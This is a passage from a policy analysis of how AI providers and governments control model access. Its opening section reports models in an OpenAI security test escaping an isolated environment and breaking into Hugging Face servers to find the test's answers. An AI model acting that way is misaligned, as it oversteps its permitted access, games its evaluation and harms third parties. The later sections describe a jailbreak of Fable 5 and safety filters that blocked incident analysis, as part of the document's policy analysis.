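All of these measures control what customers can do. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of models that its own staff were testing, and no customer was involved.

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could find and exploit security flaws. Staff had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. The models were supposed to work in an environment isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model hub, to look for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model carried out most of the activity.

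The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face's part comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw AI agents exchanging messages in an unplanned way and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
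| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
| 19 July | OpenAI received a new alert about activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found the connection, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
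| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and stopped it on its own servers. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies' teams connected. OpenAI stopped the tests a week after the break-in ended, and 23 days after its on-call staff let an earlier run continue.

The delay occurred because the people who could have used the off switch did not realise they needed to. OpenAI held the weights and ran the tests, so it had more power over these models than any provider has over one running on a customer's machine. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI has since written that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

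After OpenAI decided to act, it took time to stop everything. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but they then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A laboratory may be running many versions of a model in different experiments, so it needs an inventory of them as well as the authority to stop them.

None of this interrupted OpenAI's products, and banning customers would not have helped. The protections around those products might have helped if OpenAI had used them in the test. When OpenAI later repeated the same kind of test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. This is OpenAI's own after-the-event result, but it suggests that a model can be much more dangerous inside a company than in the product the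 company sells. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

The evidence here is better than for the bans because the victim, Hugging Face, published its own account before it knew who was responsible. The account also shows a drawback of central control. Hugging Face first tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. It says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident.

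## When providers cut off their own customers

Hosted providers also withdraw access for reasons that have little to do with a dangerous model. A provider may distrust a customer's new owner, run short of computing capacity or decide to maintain fewer models. Such withdrawals add to the dependency cost in the formula above, and the damage depends heavily on how much notice the customer gets. With the invented figures used there, a customer loses $50,000 a day and needs ten days to find a substitute. It would lose $450,000 with one day's notice, $250,000 with five days' notice, and nothing beyond the effort of moving with 76 days' notice. Parler, Windsurf and Cursor, three of the customers described below, received roughly those notice periods.

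### Parler and the 30-day clause

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on AWS. Its position resembled that of a business renting an AI model, and its dispute is the only one here that produced a court ruling.

Supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 9 January AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend the company's account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. Parler, which said it had 15 million user accounts, went offline on the night of 10 January.

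Parler sued in the morning, arguing that AWS owed it 30 days to correct any breach. Their contract let either side terminate if a serious breach remained uncorrected 30 days after notice. In the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein pointed to the next provision, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend immediately if it determined that the customer was in breach, and Parler did not deny that its users' posts broke AWS's rules. In practice, a customer in breach got 30 days only if AWS chose not to terminate sooner.

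Parler also alleged that AWS had acted to help Twitter, a competing network. Rothstein called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight". AWS did not host Twitter's main service at the time, although in December 2020 it had announced a contract to do so.

On 21 January Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service. Even if she had granted the order, Parler would already have been offline for ten days. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent posts so soon after a riot. A hospital that lost a diagnostic model in a billing dispute would have a much stronger public-interest argument, but it might well have signed the same kind of contract.

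On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones page that relied on a Russian-owned service, as Rosenblatt reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* (2021). The full network returned in mid-February, about five weeks after the shutdown, through SkySilk, a small hosting company in Los Angeles. Parler had warned the court that it faced "extinction", but a year later it had up to a million active users. That figure is hard to compare with 15 million registered accounts, and Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores, so nobody can say how much of the damage AWS did.

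### Anthropic's refusals in 2025

Windsurf, a coding tool that let programmers use models from several companies, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought from it for the Claude 3 series. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time.

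Windsurf bought replacement capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, but not enough for all its users. It withdrew Claude from free and trial users, unless they had their own Anthropic accounts, and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. The division of control between provider and host helped Windsurf, because it could still get Claude through other hosts after the provider cut it off.

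OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf. When Cognition announced the deal, about six weeks after the cut-off, it said that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. The timing suggests that OpenAI's planned purchase mattered more to Anthropic's decision than the capacity shortage did, though Anthropic's capacity may have grown in those six weeks.

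WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that week, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry and that its own models remained available to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

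That exception matters for safety, since developers find weaknesses in each other's models by testing them. But Anthropic decides what counts as a safety evaluation. A clause against competing products also gives the seller of a general-purpose model wide discretion. Because Anthropic sells tools for programming, office work and research, many of its customers make competing products.

In early September 2025, without a government order, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. The rule covers any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore lost its right to use Claude, and Anthropic announced no transition period.

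Anthropic said it made the rule because Chinese law can oblige companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, Claude might help the Chinese military, and Chinese companies could use Claude to train models that compete with Anthropic's. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annual rate of sales had just passed $5 billion, so it was giving up perhaps a few percent. This makes a purely commercial motive less likely, at least in the short run.

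The Chinese company Z.AI almost immediately offered Claude users free credit and help moving to its own model. The rule also did not keep Chinese companies away from Claude, judging by the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba. A subsidiary that obeyed the rule and lost access might have kept it by disguising itself.

### The Cursor shutoff that did not happen

Cursor is a code editor whose users can choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models.

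According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the company had a limited time to cancel its custom agreement with Cursor after a change of control, meaning a new owner. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, 76 days after its 28 August notice, and called this the longest notice the contract provided. It would keep supplying existing models until then but would not supply future ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

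OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It alleged that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI made no such accusation against Cursor, a customer of nearly four years.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the companies were talking. He also said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*.

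Cursor had substitutes for OpenAI's models. Anthropic announced within hours that it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, and Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released their own model, Grok 4.5, in July. For this reason, The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) called OpenAI's leverage "thinner than it looks". Programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could have kept using them in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

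OpenAI never shut off access. When 12 November arrived, it extended the deadline, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Faisal writes in *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) that the extension covered only existing models. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Reuters confirms in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) that the agreement replaces the plan to wind down the contract.

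Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says it obtained stronger protections governing how customers can use its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both companies made the deal possible. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

This sequence resembles the hold-up that Klein and colleagues described, but it would also make sense if OpenAI was worried about SpaceX copying its models and the new protections reduced that worry. The price would help to distinguish the two explanations. If SpaceX now pays much more for the same service, a hold-up is more plausible. If only the rules on copying changed, OpenAI's stated reason is more plausible.

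### Rationing and retirement

A provider can also restrict a customer without closing its account. In March 2026 Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted, and the limits were still in place in late June, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Nusca's Fortune newsletter *Google* (2026). The shortage delayed some of Meta's AI projects, and Meta urged staff to use AI more sparingly. Both companies declined to comment.

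Meta had been using Gemini to find scams and remove harmful content because it did this better than Meta's own Llama models. The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) reports that Meta was already moving such work to Muse Spark, its own newer model. Nobody has published evidence that more scams got through, but the case shows that a limit set by an AI provider can affect a customer's safety process.

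The shortage appears to have been real. The limits affected several of Google's customers, and Google had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $8,400 per chip. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. The shortage doesn't by itself explain why the limits hit Meta particularly hard, though Meta may simply have asked for the most.

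Retiring a model affects everyone who uses it, including people who have no dispute with the provider. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they liked its warmer manner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days.

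OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, announcing the decision on 29 January 2026 and removing the model on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, since people without a subscription could no longer choose it. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people. AWS gives businesses at least three times as much notice when it retires a model from Bedrock.

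In April 2025, OpenAI had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users. Some of the users who most wanted to keep the model may also have been most at risk from depending on it, so removing it could have both harmed and protected them. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o mainly to concentrate on models that more people used.

The table sets out the notice periods and terms. "Unpublished" means that neither company has released the information.

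| Provider and customer | Stated reason | Contract basis | Notice | Share of customer's traffic affected | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Parler, January 2021 | Posts inciting violence | Immediate suspension or termination for breach | About 1 day | All | Another host | Offline for about five weeks; court refused an injunction |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Likely sale to OpenAI; scarce capacity | Unpublished | Less than 5 days | Nearly all direct Claude 3 capacity; share of total unpublished | Claude through other hosts; Gemini | Direct access back in about six weeks, under a new owner |
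| Anthropic and OpenAI, reported August 2025 | Use of Claude by a competitor's technical staff | Ban on building competing products or models | Unpublished | Unpublished | OpenAI's own models | Access remained for benchmarking and safety tests |
| Anthropic and Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Security; copying of models | Regional restrictions in terms of service | None announced | All permitted use; number of customers unpublished | Chinese models, including open weights | Rule introduced; evasion continued |
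| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | Distrust of the new owner | Right to cancel after a change of control | 76 days | None in the end; planned share unpublished | Claude, Grok, users' own OpenAI accounts | Extension, then a new agreement on 2 December |
| Google and Meta, March 2026 | Scarce capacity | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Muse Spark | Limits still in place in late June |
| OpenAI and GPT-4o users, August 2025 | Replacement by GPT-5 | Unpublished | None | All use of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 | Back within days for subscribers |
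| OpenAI and GPT-4o users, February 2026 | Low use | Unpublished | 15 days | 0.1% of users a day | Newer GPT models | Permanent removal from ChatGPT |

The traffic column has the largest gaps, and a regulator would need it most because the harm from a cutoff depends on how many of the customer's requests the model handles. A business would be inconvenienced if that share were 5%, but could fail if it were 80%.

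### How convincing the providers' reasons are

The size of the campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba makes the concern about copying more credible. Copying also weakens the safety case for a central switch. If a company trains an imitation of Claude and publishes its weights, Anthropic can't withdraw the imitation. A provider that wants to be able to withdraw its model therefore has a reason to deny access to companies likely to copy it.

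Notice periods give a rough check on claims of urgent danger. AWS said Parler posed an immediate risk of violence and cut it off within about a day. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice it could, which would make little sense if continued access to the existing models were dangerous. Withholding Astra while keeping the older models available is more consistent with OpenAI's account, because a stronger model could do more damage in untrustworthy hands, but it would also have been a good way to pressure a competitor.

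A claim of scarcity is harder for outsiders to check. Every provider has finite computing capacity, and it is sensible to give long-standing partners priority. But providers don't publish who asked for capacity and who received it, so a provider can cite scarcity whenever it prefers one customer to another. Kaplan gave both reasons for cutting off Windsurf, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each one mattered.

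Terms of service have a similar weakness, because many customers break some rule and the provider can choose which breaches to act on. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani doubts that AWS treated Parler as it treated other customers. He thinks current events and public relations influenced AWS's decision. He accepts that uneven enforcement shouldn't by itself give Parler a legal claim, but he finds it unfair that the immediate-termination clause could override the 30 days.

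Goldman, a law professor, takes AWS's side in the same post. AWS faced legal and reputational risks if it continued to serve Parler after learning about the posts, and it had asked only that Parler moderate them. He also blames Parler for depending on a single supplier for something it couldn't operate without. Having a second supplier is sensible for a company that can afford one, but that advice is less helpful to the programmers who used Cursor or the subscribers who used GPT-4o, who had no part in negotiating the contract.

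### What competition law offers a customer

Companies in the United States are generally free to choose their customers, even if the customer is a competitor. An important exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell its smaller competitor lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it, partly because the company seemed willing to lose sales to hurt the competitor. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of the law.

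Cursor could have pointed to some similarities. OpenAI was ending a voluntary relationship of almost four years with a large customer that a competitor had just bought. But OpenAI was willing to sell the same models to Cursor's users at its standard price, while the Aspen company refused even retail sales. Cursor would also have had to show that OpenAI had monopoly power or was close to getting it, which would have been difficult when Anthropic was offering more capacity the same day.

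European law sets a similar obstacle. In *Bronner* (1998), a newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice required the smaller publisher to show that the service was indispensable and that a refusal would be likely to eliminate all competition from that publisher. The Next Web points out that EU rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, so they don't help customers whose provider cuts them off.

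These tests make competition law most useful when there is no good substitute, which is also when a cut-off does the most damage. But they apply to the market as a whole, and a particular customer may be unable to switch even when there are several suppliers. A hospital that needs ten days to test a replacement is helped little by having four other models to choose from. Negotiating a long notice period before signing would protect it better.

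### Do suppliers use access against rivals?

Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor each competed with the provider that restricted them, or had an owner or likely buyer that did. IDC (2026), a market research firm, concluded from OpenAI's notice to Cursor that model access had become a way to compete. The withdrawal would have strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, by removing a leading alternative for using OpenAI's models. Windsurf's recovery under a different owner also supports the claim, because its customers and product were much the same in June and July, and the obvious difference was that OpenAI was no longer about to own it.

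But the Cursor case is also evidence against a general rule, because competition does not explain why OpenAI gave notice while Anthropic increased its supply. Both compete with SpaceX's Grok models and sell their own coding tools. Their relations with SpaceX differ, however. OpenAI had spent a year in court against Musk, while Anthropic rented an entire data centre from SpaceX. Cutting off Cursor could have put that capacity at risk, and even without that risk, Anthropic had reason to want the business OpenAI was giving up.

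Google likewise sold Gemini to Meta and rented chips from SpaceX. Anthropic kept part of OpenAI's access open, and OpenAI said it had left its own models available to Anthropic. Companies in this industry evidently do a lot of business with their competitors. The cases support a narrower claim, that a provider may restrict a customer when a competitor buys it or tries to, especially if the provider needs nothing from that competitor. The evidence for even this claim is only two takeovers, Windsurf's and Cursor's, and one of them never led to a cut-off.

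Parler and the users of GPT-4o don't fit the claim. Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned companies partly fits, since Anthropic named competition among its concerns, but the rule applies equally to a Chinese-owned bank with no interest in building AI.

Testing the claim properly would require data on customers who kept their access. Suppose that providers restrict 2% of rivals and 2% of other customers. Rivalry would then have no effect, but newspapers might still report mainly the cut-offs of rivals, because a dispute between Altman and Musk is more newsworthy than an accounting firm losing its account. If the rates were 10% for rivals and 1% for other customers, the press might report the same cases.

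Press reports also miss disputes that both sides prefer to keep quiet. A customer may accept a higher price to avoid being cut off, or say nothing in the hope of getting its access back. Most business customers lack the large audiences and good reasons to go public that Mohan and OpenAI had. Anthropic publishes a count of banned accounts but doesn't say how many belonged to established businesses or how many it closed for commercial reasons. No provider publishes a total of the customers it has cut off along with the reason and how much notice each one got.

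## When governments order or cause a cut-off

Sometimes a government orders a provider to withdraw a model. In other cases it forbids business with certain people or companies, and each provider has to work out whom to disconnect. A cautious provider may disconnect more people than the law requires.

### Sanctions on software customers

In August 2019 President Trump signed an order that blocked American dealings with the Venezuelan government. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, read the order broadly and announced in October that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela, including those of private designers and photographers. It gave users about three weeks to save their files. On 28 October Adobe said that the US government had granted it a licence to continue, and the accounts stayed open.

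In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft disputed the claim that it had cut off the court as a whole, saying it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. That statement left it unclear who had disconnected him.

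The US sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the same court, in August 2025. He told *Le Monde* in November that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. An American AI provider could close an account for the same reason, though none of the services he named was an AI service.

Sanctions can also come from a government other than the provider's own. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. A few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

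Adobe's customers and Nayara kept or regained their services because Adobe could ask Washington for a licence and Nayara could afford to sue. Guillou had less leverage than either company.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

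Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing security flaws.

US officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press accounts named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the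 government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

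On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new release. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic kept them running. It received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that day. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

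Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Vetted Glasswing partners |
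| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | US organisations approved by the government |
| From 1 July | The public, at first on Anthropic's own platforms | The approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The controls lasted 18 days, but some customers waited longer for Fable 5. Anthropic could reopen its own platforms on 1 July, but for AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft it promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.

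### Why a rule about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The directive required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to Fable 5, whether in Beijing, London or Anthropic's own offices. On paper, Americans in the United States could have kept using it. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology inside the country to someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*.

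Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The directive took effect at once, and Lutnick's letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. A wrong guess about a single user could have broken the law, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

More time would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic could have asked individual subscribers for passports, but many people use Claude through an employer's account or another company's cloud. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that cloud hosts, resellers and business customers would have had to enforce the rule too. Greenberg Traurig says companies would also have had to check automated systems that send requests on behalf of foreign staff.

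Mythos 5's short list of vetted customers didn't help either, because a list of organisations is enough to remove one telecoms company but not to identify the foreign employees of an American bank. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how Lutnick avoided this problem on 26 June by exempting the foreign employees of the approved partners and of Anthropic.

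The government may have wanted a complete shutdown from the start. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). If officials had wanted to stop only foreign use, they could have given Anthropic a few weeks to introduce identity checks. Export law instead gave them a quick way to get the withdrawal that Anthropic had refused at lunchtime.

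### The legal basis

The directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a certain export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that the Commerce Department regularly uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

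Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation requires licences when an export might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department published opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that these were still on the department's website in June 2026. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which Congress would hardly need to do if the department already had that power.

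The department could reply that chatbot access is a controlled release because foreign companies can use a model's answers to copy it through distillation, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make chatbot access one.

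*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as technology. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. The Harvard essay adds that the letter named the two models and not their outputs.

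The military-intelligence rule was also an odd choice for a worldwide ban because it is aimed at particular countries. The directive applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot use, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Rozenshtein was more cautious and considered the authority plausible. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) also warned against assuming that the government would lose, because courts give it wide leeway on national security.

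Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer that makes software for lawyers, sued over the directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic was not a party to the case. It had obeyed the directive and negotiated. Most companies threatened with criminal prosecution would probably do the same, so a legally doubtful order can be as effective as a sound one.

Under the settlement, the government lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promise to look for security risks, work with officials on release standards and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal. The law firm also contrasts the episode with an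 executive order of 2 June, which had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

### Whether the danger justified the order

The government never published a full explanation. Its reasons come from Sacks, from unnamed officials and from what it asked Anthropic to change.

Officials believed that no other company's model matched Mythos. One told Axios that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the national security agencies could strengthen their defences. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a fix or a pause would have avoided the order. Officials also worried about who might be using the technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions reports that a Chinese group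 had gained access.

Some of Anthropic's statements support this caution. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic has said that someone will probably find a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. Outsiders had found a narrower jailbreak within three days of the release. An official who couldn't tell how much it unlocked might reasonably have wanted to stop the model while experts investigated.

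The hole turned out to be small. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

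For the abilities in Amazon's report, q in the earlier formula (the share of harm that substitutes would cause anyway) was close to 1. The clearest example of a substitute is Kimi K2.7, whose weights the US government cannot recall. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore prevented almost none of that harm, however quickly Anthropic did it.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the result has some independent support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The Commerce Department had shut the model down, but Anthropic says that researchers at the department's own testing centre,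 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* argues that Anthropic's position is contradictory. The company had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, then defended Fable 5 by saying that other models could do the same things. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak unlocked only a small part of what the model can do. But Anthropic's tests addressed what Amazon had found. They can't rule out that someone would have found a broader jailbreak later, and some officials were worried about what might come next.

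The government's treatment of other companies is harder to reconcile with its reasons. The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were necessary, they should also have applied to other companies' models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials believed that only Mythos crossed the line, which would explain the difference, but the jailbreak didn't support that belief because GPT-5.5 could match what Fable 5 had done.

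The order also covered Mythos 5, even though the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Vetted partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did lost access to it. When the government began to relent, it first let Americans use Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. That sequence makes more sense if officials were at least as worried about foreign access as about the jailbreak.

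To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published how many more, so nobody outside the company can compare the benefit with the inconvenience.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the repair does little to keep them from an attacker. The repair may still be useful if the technique would have gotten something worse from Fable 5.

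Anthropic has proposed judging future jailbreaks on four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how much the user gains over existing tools
- how many kinds of attack the technique works for
- how little effort an attacker needs
- how easily someone could learn the technique

Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might score fairly high on effort, because by Anthropic's description it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. With a shared scale like this, the two sides could have argued about the scores that Friday instead of each other's attitude, though they would still have had to decide how much weight to give the chance of a more serious jailbreak.

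Both sides accept that a government should sometimes be able to stop a model. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it supported such a power, provided it was based in statute and followed a fair and transparent process. Congress was considering shutdown laws by the end of 2026.

### What users lost

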